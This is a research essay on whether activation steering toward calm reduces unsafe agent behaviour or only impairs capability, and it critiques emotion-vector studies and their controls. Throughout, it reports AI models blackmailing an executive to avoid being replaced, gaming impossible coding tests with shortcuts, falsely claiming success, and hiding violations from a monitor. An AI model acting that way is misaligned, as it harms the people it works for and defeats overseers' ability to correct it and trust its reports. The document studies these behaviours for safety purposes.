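# Does calming an AI agent make it safer, or only less able to act? Testing activation steering on distress-like states

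## Calming steering and the competing explanations for fewer unsafe actions

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs. Researchers add a chosen vector (a long list of numbers) to the model's internal activity without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. In 2026 several groups tried this with vectors associated with emotions. Steering a model towards calm, or away from desperation, made it blackmail or cheat less often in some of their tests. On this basis, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested that strengthening representations of calm could make a model less likely to write code that games its tests.

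Whether a lower rate of unsafe actions is good news depends on why it falls. An agent also blackmails and cheats less if it has stopped trying or can no longer write a working command. "Calm" and "distress" here mean internal representations that shift a model's behaviour roughly as those emotions would shift a person's. Anthropic says its results leave open whether models feel anything, and the arguments below don't depend on the answer.

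### Agents, turns and the residual stream

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer users' questions, from agents, which can also write and run code, manage files and finish tasks that span several applications.

An agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the one in Codex, the company's coding agent. A program sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the program to do something, such as run a set of tests. The program does it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. One reply together with its result is a turn, and one complete run of the agent on a task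 is an episode. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

The agent's earlier words are part of its later input, so if steering causes a slip or a change of tone at turn 3, it is still there at turn 30. The agent also acts only through tool calls, and a garbled call does nothing, so a steered agent can fail to do harm simply because the program can no longer parse its commands.

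Steering acts on the residual stream, which *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago, 2026) defines as the running vector of each token that successive layers of the model read and update. The paper's own model, a small one that specialises in cybersecurity, has 32 layers and a vector of 2,560 numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, and the vector that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and the further a token's vector extends in a concept's direction, the more active the concept is at that token. If that is right, adding a little of the direction to the vector should make the concept more active even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

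### How researchers make an emotion vector

The usual method comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic's summary describes. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters in that state, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through what the character did, thought and said. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream.

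They began by averaging. For each story they took the mean of the residual stream over its tokens, starting from the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then the mean over all the stories for that emotion. Call the result for emotion *e* μₑ. Much of μₑ has nothing to do with *e*, because every story is a paragraph of English prose in which something happens to somebody. So they subtracted the mean over all the emotions:

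rₑ = μₑ − (1/171) Σ μₑ′

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. What remains is the way in which calm stories, for instance, differ from the average emotional story. It follows that "calm" in this recipe means calm by comparison with the rest of the list, which includes "panicked", "furious" and "sleepy", and not by comparison with a plain technical manual.

A further step removes variation that also occurs in text without emotional content. The researchers collected the model's activity on neutral dialogues and found its principal components, the directions along which that activity varies most, keeping enough of them to account for half the variance. If P is the operation that picks out the part of a vector lying along those components, then

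vₑ = rₑ − P rₑ

This is called "projecting out", and it seems to matter only modestly. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it steadied the readings from token to token and that their qualitative findings held without it.

Finally, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues divide vₑ by its length to get a unit vector, which keeps only its direction and not its strength. They used 360 stories per emotion (61,560 in all) and 1,004 neutral dialogues, averaged the activations over every token of each story, and obtained one direction per emotion at each of the 32 layers. This took less than an hour on two GPUs and required no training.

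The vectors reflect meaning as well as wording. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message about taking a painkiller and changed only the number of milligrams, activity along the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous, and activity along "calm" fell. Related emotions also have vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the cybersecurity model, "happy" and "joyful" score 0.97, and "optimistic" and "upset" score −0.83.

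Still, an average over stories captures whatever the stories have in common, and stories about desperate people very often involve running out of options. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used this overlap in *Breaking Bad*. They built a direction from 1,774 short narratives about 50 everyday tasks, from tuning a piano to recovering corrupted data, by subtracting the average for tasks going well from the average for tasks going badly. The instructions ruled out emotional words, and none of the narratives involved cheating. They call the result task badness, which is distress-like but not an emotion vector in the strict sense.

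### The steering formula and its geometry

With a unit direction v in hand, steering is one line of arithmetic, which the researchers apply at a chosen layer to the vector h of every token they want to steer:

h ← h + s‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and *s* is the dose, expressed as a fraction of that length. A positive dose adds the direction, a negative dose subtracts it, and a dose of zero leaves h unchanged.

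Suppose h and v are at right angles, so that the token's vector initially points neither towards nor away from calm. The old vector and the added piece form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths ‖h‖ and s‖h‖, and the new vector is the long side. The angle between the new vector and the old one is arctan *s*, and by Pythagoras' theorem the new vector is √(1 + s²) times as long. At *s* = 0.05 the vector turns by just under 3 degrees and its length barely changes. At 0.2 it turns by about 11 degrees and grows by about 2%, and at 0.5 it turns by nearly 27 degrees and grows by 12%. Steering at the doses researchers favour is therefore mostly a rotation. In the model Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, each layer also rescales the vector to a standard size before processing it, so the rotation is very likely what matters.

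When h already points partly towards v, adding and subtracting v change the length of h by different amounts. If θ is the angle between them, the length changes by a factor of √(1 + 2s cos θ + s²). With cos θ = 0.3, adding at a dose of 0.2 lengthens the vector by about 8%, while subtracting at the same dose shortens it by about 4%.

"Calming steering" covers two different interventions, adding a calm-like direction and subtracting a distress-like one. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the task badness vector of the model Qwen3.6-27B into a remainder and an emotional part, a combination of 53 emotion directions that accounts for 34% of the vector's squared length. The emotional part has a cosine of roughly −0.5 with calm. Subtracting that part alone, rescaled to unit length, at a dose of 0.2 therefore moves the state by about 0.1 towards calm and by about 0.17 in directions at right angles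 to calm. The measured result includes any effects of both movements.

Doses from different experiments are also only loosely comparable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scale the push by each token's length, as in the formula above, and warn that scaling by an average can overdose ordinary tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues scale by the average length at the steered layer over a large dataset. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, argues for stating the push as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length, because that length changes with depth and between models. Raj adds that researchers would still need to find a workable setting for each model.

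### What could make the rate fall

A change in behaviour after steering does not show that the intended concept caused it. As *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) points out, the change might also come from a broadly disruptive direction or from an accident in how the researchers built the vector. If an agent misbehaves less after calming steering, at least six explanations are worth separating. They differ in what they predict for four countable outcomes: honest success on tasks that have a solution, persistence with honest attempts, honest reports of failure, and broken outputs.

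Calming steering may reduce unsafe actions by reducing distress-like pressure, which is the explanation that would make it attractive. On this view, repeated failure or a looming threat builds up an internal state that makes shortcuts more likely, and steering reduces that state. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader version of this idea. It uses "functional welfare" for welfare-like states that causally influence a model's behaviour, whatever its moral status, and argues that developers should monitor these states and shape them in training as a matter of safety. If steering works by removing pressure, the agent should misbehave less without becoming less capable. It should solve as many solvable tasks as before, keep trying honest fixes for longer, admit when no fix works, and still write well-formed output. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues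 found something close to this in Qwen3.6-27B when they subtracted a moderate dose of task badness on a coding task with contradictory tests. Runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit, and the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy.

Unsafe actions would also fall if steering weakened the agent's pursuit of goals, but this would be a much less welcome explanation. Blackmail requires the agent to notice the leverage, form a plan and write the email. Editing a test file takes less work but still some, so an agent that did less of everything would do less of both. The signs would be shorter runs and fewer successes on hard but solvable tasks, which take many attempts. Honest reports of failure would increase, however, because an agent that gives up early will often say so. This is a problem for any test built on an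 impossible task, where the right response is to stop and report, because a listless agent will do that sooner than a conscientious one.

The blackmail test has the same weakness in a worse form. In the version that Sofroniew and colleagues used, an AI email assistant learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a typical harmless run, the assistant thinks the matter over, notes that none of the emails needs a reply, and does nothing, which counts as safe.

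There is some indirect reason to think that an emotion vector could reduce an agent's drive in general. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models along directions for dozens of behaviours and scored the effect of each on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the direction-behaviour pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation, with initiative and long explanations at one end and terseness at the other. They did not test emotion vectors or agent tasks. But if so many kinds of steering change how much a model does, anyone claiming that calming steering is an exception needs evidence.

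The crudest explanation is that steering makes the agent incoherent. Strong enough steering in any direction pushes the residual stream into regions that the later layers did not process in training, and the output stops making sense. If this explains the drop in unsafe actions, success should fall on every kind of task, runs should end early or loop, and honest reports should become rarer, because the agent needs to write coherently to produce them. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compared activation steering with a different steering method and found that activation steering led to significantly more outputs that were incoherent or in the wrong format. Activation steering also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, in 9 of 12 scenarios. Incoherence is the easiest of the six explanations to detect, if evaluators count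 broken runs separately from honest ones.

Steering may also reduce cheating by stopping the agent from noticing its own failure. If an agent cheats because it registers that a task is going badly, it has no reason to cheat when it mistakes a failed test for a passed one. It would still succeed on solvable tasks, and its prose and tool calls would look normal, but it would falsely claim success instead of reporting failure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw this at strong doses. They point out that the obvious check, testing the agent on solvable tasks, misses the problem because an agent that believes it has passed such a task is usually right.

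Calming steering could also reduce unsafe actions by making the model refuse more often. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and earlier work that Sofroniew and colleagues cite showed that emotion steering can change how often a model refuses. An agent that declines a task at turn 1 never gets the chance to cheat on it. It would also lose honest successes by refusing legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones. When refusing, the agent would say that it will not do the task, whereas an agent that failed honestly would say that it cannot.

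There is little evidence on whether calming steering changes refusal. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues steered with five emotion directions, and none of their model's 79 decisions to refuse or answer a request changed. A standard score for how well the model sorted the requests, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.804 and 0.805. But a separate decision component beside the text generator does this sorting, while a refusal in the middle of a task would come from the generator. They also report that the calm and refusal directions affect largely unrelated sets of neurons. This is mildly reassuring, but Ong and colleagues found that a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction does not indicate that steering will leave refusal unchanged. Counting refusals directly is easy and would give stronger evidence.

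The remaining explanation is that the calming vector may represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that models may organise their internal activity around features of a situation, such as how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, how many options remain and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from emotional stories would capture some of this activity even if the activity didn't represent emotion. The vector would then be a proxy for the model's representation of its situation. When emotion and situation go together, as they do when an agent keeps failing a test, this explanation predicts the same results as reduced pressure. The predictions differ when emotion and situation don't go together. For example, an agent hiding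 a known violation from a monitor might write more calmly under calming steering but continue to hide it.

The table sets these predictions side by side, each by comparison with the unsteered agent.

| Explanation | Honest success on solvable tasks | Persistence | Honest reports of failure | Broken outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less distress-like pressure | Same or higher | Longer honest effort | More | Same |
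| Weaker goal pursuit | Lower, most of all on hard tasks | Shorter | More, and earlier | Same |
| Incoherence | Lower everywhere | Early stops or loops | Fewer | More |
| Failure goes unnoticed | Same | Fewer real attempts | Fewer, with false claims of success | Same |
| More refusal | Lower on borderline requests | Ends almost at once | Fewer; the agent declines | Same |
| Direction encodes a situation | As for less pressure where emotion and situation coincide | Likewise | Likewise | Same |

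Both explanations could be true. Weak steering might relieve pressure on the agent, while strong steering might leave it unable to perceive its situation. The cheating rate could fall smoothly as steering strength increases from one level to the other.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, researchers run an agent 100 times on a coding task whose tests contradict each other. Without steering, 60 runs cheat, 30 report honestly that the task cannot be done, and 10 break down in malformed tool calls or endless repetition. With calming steering, only 20 of 100 runs cheat. This drop is too large to attribute to chance.

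A paper that reports only that steering cut cheating from 60% to 20% leaves out how the other 80 of the 100 steered runs ended. If 70 ended in an honest report and 10 broke down, steering turned 40 cheating runs into honest ones with no visible damage. But if 20 ended in an honest report and 60 broke down, breakdowns rose from 10 to 60, enough to account for all 40 fewer cheating runs and a fall in honest reports from 30 to 20. In that case, steering made the agent less likely to report honestly.

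Leaving out the broken runs helps a little. Among runs that reach some conclusion, the unsteered agent cheats in 60 of 90, or 67%. If steering produces 70 honest reports, the steered agent cheats in 20 of 90, or 22%. If it produces 60 breakdowns, the steered agent cheats in 20 of 40, or 50%, a far smaller improvement. Even that may overstate the benefit of steering. Agents tend to cheat late, after several honest attempts have failed, so a fault that cuts runs short at random is more likely to remove runs that would have ended in cheating.

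The outcome with 70 honest reports is also open to doubt. If the unsteered agent typically tried a dozen fixes before it reported failure and the steered one tries only one, weaker goal pursuit explains the 70 reports as well as less pressure does. Researchers couldn't detect this difference from the three totals. They would have to look at the length of the runs, or give the steered agent a solvable task that takes a dozen attempts.

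### Four controls

A random-direction control repeats the experiment at the same dose with a vector that has no intended meaning. If random vectors reduce cheating as much as the calm vector does, the reduction comes from disturbing the model, not from calm. Random vectors usually have little effect. In the experiments of Ong and colleagues, they moved scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect of a meaningful direction was 0.20 to 0.25. But in a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed one is typically around 1/√*d*, which is 0.02 for *d* = 2,560. Random vectors are therefore nearly always at right angles to the calm vector and, as Luo and colleagues stress, probe only that narrow region. The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers match and count these controls. A random-direction control is good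 evidence against incoherence caused by the size of the push. It provides almost no evidence about weaker goal pursuit, unnoticed failure or refusal, since the calm direction might cause any of these through what it encodes.

A dose-response curve plots the rate of a behaviour against the steering dose on both sides of zero. If calming works by relieving pressure, cheating should fall as distress is subtracted and rise as it is added. If steering works by damaging the agent, the curve should have a hump, because a strong push in either direction leaves the agent too impaired to cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues found half of such a hump with anger. Blackmail peaked at a dose of about +0.025 and then declined, apparently because extreme anger disrupted planning. At +0.1 the assistant exposed the affair to the entire company, which gave up its leverage but was hardly better behaviour. A task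 on which the unsteered agent nearly always cheats is unsuitable for this test because it cannot show an increase. Even a steady slope through zero does not rule out weaker goal pursuit, since cheating would also rise and fall with the dose if the direction encoded drive.

Capability checks test whether the steered model can still do tasks unrelated to the unsafe behaviour, such as answering science questions or solving school mathematics problems. They can help detect incoherence and general loss of competence, but only in the abilities they cover. Raj chose doses for four models so that losses on three standard benchmarks should stay within three percentage points, then tried the same settings on tests not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 points on average, though most of the individual drops were too uncertain to establish on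 their own. The figure does not carry over to calm vectors in larger models, because these models had seven or eight billion parameters and were steered on traits such as sycophancy. The broader lesson, that benchmarks can miss losses in abilities they don't cover, still applies. For an agent, the capabilities most worth checking are those whose loss would look like good behaviour, namely noticing that a test has failed and persisting with a hard problem that has an answer.

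Full-length episodes let the steered agent run from the first instruction to the final report, with real tool results coming back at every turn. Short tests can mislead even about a model's ordinary answers. Raj found that when the model wrote freely, steering either for or against hallucination left the score slightly above the unsteered level. In agents, the behavior can also build up over several turns. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B runs that were going to cheat began to differ from the rest about five turns beforehand, so a test of a single reply would miss the build-up that steering is supposed to relieve. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, not a lasting mood. Steering every token therefore keeps a direction raised that would normally come and go, and a test of a single reply can't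 show what that does over hundreds of turns. Small faults also accumulate over a long run. Suppose, as an invented example, that steering gives each turn a 1% chance of a malformed call that ends the run. A test of one reply would find 99% of outputs intact, but about 40% of runs would have broken down after 50 turns, and about 60% after 90.

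## Blackmail and test cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Interest in calming steering began in April 2026, when Sofroniew and colleagues introduced their emotion vectors. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in situations where it could blackmail an executive and in others where it could cheat on a programming test. In both kinds, the model misbehaved more often when they added the "desperate" vector and less often when they added the "calm" vector.

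### The email assistant

In the blackmail test described above, the model plays Alex, an email assistant that knows the executive responsible for replacing it is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios like this one. The released model rarely blackmails, so testing it would have left almost no blackmail for calm steering to reduce.

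The researchers first measured activity along the "desperate" vector without changing it. Activity rose as the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so at that point the vector was tracking the executive's desperation. It rose again while the model wrote its own reply, and spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and settled on blackmail. It returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails. This pattern could occur even if the vector had no influence on the decision, so the researchers then steered the model along the vector to test whether it did.

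Sofroniew and colleagues give only the direction of the effects in their summary of the work, so the percentages come from other writers. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that adding desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and adding calm reduced it to zero. A news article, *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* (Rahimi), gives the same figures and adds that steering away from desperation also reduced the rate to zero. Jeong's paper is not fully reliable, since it says the vectors came from sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activity into many separate features, when the researchers averaged activity over stories. But the two accounts agree with each other and with the published directions, so the blackmail figures are probably right.

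The rise in blackmail from 22% to 72% under the "desperate" vector is more informative than the fall to zero under calm. Blackmail takes a plan and a usable email, so damaging the model would be unlikely to cause such a rise. Adding the vector, whatever it encodes, made the model do something fairly demanding more often. Damage could much more easily produce a rate of zero, because a run in which the assistant does nothing counts as safe. Interpreting that rate would require reading what the assistant did instead in the calm runs.

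### Coding tests that no honest program can pass

The second test uses programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution can meet. In one, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a tight time limit. Its first attempt is correct but too slow. The model then finds that the test lists all share a mathematical property, and it writes a shortcut that works only for lists with that property. For example, if every test list were evenly spaced, like 3, 5, 7, 9, the function could multiply the number of items by the average of the first and last instead of adding them all up. It would pass the tests but give wrong answers on ordinary lists.

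Activity along the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering again had the expected effects. Adding desperation or subtracting calm increased cheating, and adding calm reduced it.

The size of this effect is less certain than the size of the blackmail effect. Rahimi reports that desperation raised cheating from roughly 5% to roughly 70%, but the article is labeled as written with AI assistance, and it doesn't make clear whether 5% is the unsteered rate or the rate with desperation subtracted. If 5% is the unsteered rate, desperation multiplied cheating about fourteenfold, and calm could lower it by only five percentage points. If 5% is the rate with desperation subtracted, the unsteered model may have cheated much more often. Only the directions of the cheating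 effects are therefore safe to rely on.

### Anger, nervousness and composed cheating

Several other results conflict with the idea that less distress simply means better behaviour. In the anger result described earlier, blackmail rose at moderate doses but gave way to public exposure at high ones. A scorer who counts only blackmail would record that change as an improvement. Similarly, a lower blackmail rate under calm steering does not show that other harms also fell.

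Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model had lost its hesitation. Nervousness is ordinarily considered distress-like, so subtracting it counts as calming steering under the definition used here, yet it made the model more dangerous. Some distress-like directions seem to push the model towards drastic action while others hold it back, so lowering all of them together could make the model safer or more dangerous. The choice of intervention also matters. Adding calm may weaken nervousness too, since the two vectors presumably point in roughly opposite directions, but any loss of hesitation was evidently too small to stop blackmail from falling in this test.

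With calm subtracted, the model sounded agitated when it cheated. It broke into capitals, questioned aloud whether it was supposed to cheat and celebrated when the tests passed. Adding desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some of those runs the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no emotional language. Peiris takes the composed runs as evidence against an emotional cause. Whatever the cause, they show that tone is a poor guide to what steering has done. A supervisor could not have identified the runs with added desperation by looking for signs of panic in the transcripts. For the same reason, a calm transcript is weak evidence that calming steering has removed the pressure to cheat.

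### The controls in the published accounts

In their summary, Sofroniew and colleagues mention one of the four controls described above, a dose-response curve for cheating, plotted for both "desperate" and "calm". The curve is evidence that disruption isn't the whole explanation, because subtracting calm raised cheating, whereas damage would have lowered it. The anger and nervousness results also support this, because a generic disturbance would not be expected to raise blackmail along one vector and lower it along another. None of this rules out weaker goal pursuit, which is also compatible with a slope through zero.

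Neither the summary nor The Decoder's news report, *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, covers random-direction controls, capability checks or the number of broken runs. Short accounts for general readers rarely list such checks, so their absence doesn't show that the full paper lacks them. But without those details, the case for calm as a safety measure needs support from experiments whose controls readers can see.

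### Emotion vectors in other models

Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot steer it. They have turned to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and most began by checking whether these models have similar vectors.

In Sonnet, the 171 emotion vectors vary most along a direction that tracks valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The next direction tracks arousal, or how keyed up it is. The correlations with human ratings are 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The valence direction is not peculiar to Claude. In the closest replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with no training as an assistant. The valence correlation was 0.72, and the first direction accounted for 26.7% of the variation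 among the vectors, against about 27% in Sonnet. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports valence correlations as high as 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, both smaller models.

Arousal replicates less consistently. Hollowell obtained a correlation of 0.67, slightly above the original, but only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers, and does not count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the correlation depended on the source of the stories. With stories by Apertus it never exceeded 0.21 in either model, while with stories by Gemma it reached 0.45. Calm differs from other pleasant states, such as excitement, largely in arousal, so a "calm" vector built from one set of stories may be closer to plain pleasantness than one built from another. Two teams that both steer with a "calm" vector may therefore be adding somewhat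 different things.

Jeong reports what looks like an outright failure. In none of the small models did opposite emotions such as "happy" and "sad" have a negative cosine similarity. The likely reason is the recipe. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all the emotions. Vectors made in the second way add up to zero, and so

0 = ‖Σ rₑ‖² = Σ ‖rₑ‖² + Σ rₑ · rₑ′

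where the last sum runs over all pairs of different emotions. The squared lengths are positive, so the last sum must be negative, and some pairs of emotions must point in opposing directions whatever the stories contain. Jeong's vectors carry no such guarantee. They all retain whatever emotional stories share in contrast to neutral text, which pushes every cosine upwards. The disagreement therefore says little about the models, and a negative cosine in the original recipe is less impressive than it looks. Only its size, and which emotions it pairs, depend on the data.

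A matching geometry is probably only weak evidence about behaviour. Hollowell found a good part of the structure in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. The valence correlation there was already 0.48. A model could represent how emotion words relate to each other without those representations determining its behaviour.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026), a reproduction in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, illustrates the gap. The vectors passed almost all of its eleven checks. For example, they picked out the intended emotion in 9 of 12 short scenarios and moved as expected when a number in the prompt became more alarming. The exception was a steering test. In Sonnet, steering with a pleasant emotion while the model reads about an activity increases its preference for that activity. In Llama, only 3 of 35 emotions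 moved preferences in the expected direction, and the relationship was almost perfectly reversed, with a correlation of −0.96.

Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training because pleasant emotions lowered the model's rating of unsafe activities more than they raised its rating of helpful ones. But in an earlier run on the same model, with fewer stories and emotions, all ten emotions tested had the expected sign, so the reversal may well come from some detail of the procedure rather than from Llama itself. The effects were also tiny. Steering with "content" moved Llama's ratings by about 5 points on average, while "blissful" moved Sonnet's by 212. Even so, anyone who builds a vector labelled "calm" should check which way it pushes before relying on it.

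### Blackmail in Gemma-4-31B and Gemma 3 12B

The most direct attempt to repeat the blackmail result is Dejan AI's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which used a compressed version of Google's Gemma-4-31B. The experimenters built the vectors using the original method and added them at layer 40 of 60, at a dose of 0.05, with 100 runs per condition. The table shows 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

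| Condition | Blackmail | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calm added | 82% | 73–88% |
| No steering | 86% | 78–91% |
| Desperation added | 89% | 81–94% |
| Calm subtracted | 91% | 84–95% |

The order is the one the Sonnet results predict, and Dejan AI concludes that the vectors causally influence the model. The numbers do not support that. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from *n* runs, the standard error of the difference is

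√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With rates of 86% and 82% and 100 runs per condition, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point fall with calm. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 6. If calm had no effect, a gap of 4 points or more would still appear in about 44% of repeated experiments. Detecting a true fall from 86% to 82% four times out of five would have taken about 1,300 runs per condition.

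Comparing the two extremes gives slightly stronger evidence. The gap between calm added and calm subtracted is 9 points, or 1.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about 6% of the time. But this is the largest of six possible comparisons, and the chance that at least one of the six would show a gap this large is higher than 6%. The ordering is also weak evidence, because if steering had no effect, calm would still come lowest and the unsteered model second lowest about one time in twelve.

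Dejan AI concedes that the high starting rate limits what the test can show. The rate can rise by only 14 points. It has plenty of room to fall, but a rate near the top is also harder to shift. For example, a push that lowers a rate of 50% to 40% multiplies the odds by two thirds. The same factor would lower a rate of 86% to about 80%, a fall of less than 6 points, which 100 runs would usually miss.

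This ceiling can't explain the whole difference from Sonnet, though. Sonnet's rise from 22% to 72% multiplied its odds of blackmail by about nine. The same change in odds would have taken Gemma from 86% to 98%, but it reached only 89%. The ceiling also wouldn't stop calm steering from lowering the rate to zero, as it reportedly did in Sonnet. Either the steering was too weak for this model, or the vectors have less influence on it in this situation. Steering can affect Gemma-4-31B, since Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used it to change how often the model cheated on a coding test, where its unsteered rate was 42%.

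The scoring may also have inflated the 86%. A program counted keywords and labeled a reply as blackmail if it contained at least two terms from a list that included "affair", "leverage" and "cc:", and more of these terms than cooperative phrases. A reply in which the model refused to use the affair as leverage could have met this test. Such errors would raise the rate in every condition and hide a real difference among replies that steering would not be expected to change.

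A smaller experiment on an older Google model, Gemma 3 12B, found a much larger effect. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* used a single direction made from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation desperately and calmly, so adding calm and subtracting desperation are the same intervention. The model resorted to blackmail in 67% of runs without steering, 13% when steered towards calm and 80% when steered towards desperation. All the calm runs remained coherent, so garbled text does not explain the fall. With 15 runs per condition, the low end of the author's stated range, the percentages correspond to 10, 2 and 12 cases of blackmail. A fall from 10 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments, but the rise from 10 to 12 is too small to be evidence of an effect on its own.

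This is better evidence that calming steering can reduce blackmail outside Claude than the Gemma-4-31B result is. But it comes from one scenario in one model, and steering could have made the model pursue its goals less strongly even though its prose stayed coherent.

### Calm and pressure in small models

The cheating result has held up less well in very small models. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, an Alibaba model with 0.8 billion parameters, four coding tasks with impossible constraints, such as finding the largest number in a list without looking through it. After its first attempt, the model received a follow-up message in one of eight tones. With the "pressure" message, 11 of 20 final answers contained shortcut language and none admitted that the task was impossible. With the "calm" message, none of the 20 contained shortcut language and 7 were openly honest.

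The pressure and calm messages differed in their instructions as well as their tone, so the results can't be attributed to tone. The pressure message told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the calm message told it that the constraint could not be met honestly and asked for the most truthful answer. Messages that shamed or threatened the model without permitting a shortcut produced shortcut language in 0 and 2 of 20 runs. Usman recognises that explicit permission seems to matter more than stress.

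That confusion also affects the steering vector, which is the average activity after pressure minus the average activity after calm. Permission to cheat probably makes up a large part of the vector. Usman added and subtracted the vector and measured how likely the model was to pick the shortcut, which was always option B, in four two-option questions. In a 2B model from the same family, steering had the expected effect. Calm lowered the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 44.8%, and pressure raised it to 58.7%. In the 0.8B model the effects were reversed, with calm raising the probability from 15.8% to 27.2% and pressure lowering it to 11.8%.

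Usman suggests that the larger model may have more coherent machinery for honesty, or that four questions are too few to give a stable answer. The difference could also come from the answer format. The vector was added at the final layer, with no later layer to process it, so it acted almost directly on the probabilities of the next token, which was the letter A or B. If the vector happened to favour one letter for reasons unrelated to calm or cheating, it would shift the answers to all four questions toward that letter. Swapping the letters on half the questions would have exposed this, and random vectors would have shown how large such accidental shifts tend to be. The paper reports neither check, so the reversal at 0.8B is weak evidence against calming steering, and the 2B result is equally weak evidence for it.

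*Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* reports a contrary finding in another small model, Gemma-2-2B. The finding deserves little weight, because the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post as machine-written and the two AI judges that scored the runs agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. On a task where the model could fake a pass by changing a setting, adding calm alone made almost no difference, but adding calm and confidence together raised cheating from 26% to 44%. On a second task, where the model could copy a stored answer, adding calm reduced cheating from 46% to 13%, and subtracting calm reduced it to 24%. We would expect cheating to fall in both cases if steering disrupted the model regardless of whether it added calm.

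## What random-direction controls have shown

A random-direction control would have helped to show whether calm had anything to do with the fall in cheating on the second Gemma-2-2B task, or whether steering of the same strength in any direction would have had the same effect. Researchers usually make the random vector by drawing each of its numbers independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and scaling the result to the length of the calm vector.

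Vectors of equal length can still disrupt a model by different amounts. The model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to most, so a typical random vector barely changes what the model computes.

### Equal length and equal disruption

A fairer comparison matches vectors by how much they disturb the model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p(x) be the unsteered model's probability for token x coming next, and q(x) the steered model's. Then

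KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as steering makes previously likely tokens unlikely. For example, if two tokens have a 50% chance each and steering changes this to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1.

For a small push of length *c* along a unit direction v, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

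KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix, the Fisher information, that records how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Matching lengths fixes *c* but leaves vᵀFv free. Suppose, to invent a figure, that this factor is 25 times larger for calm than for a typical random vector. A random vector of the same length would then cause one twenty-fifth of the disruption, and it would have to be five times as long to cause as much.

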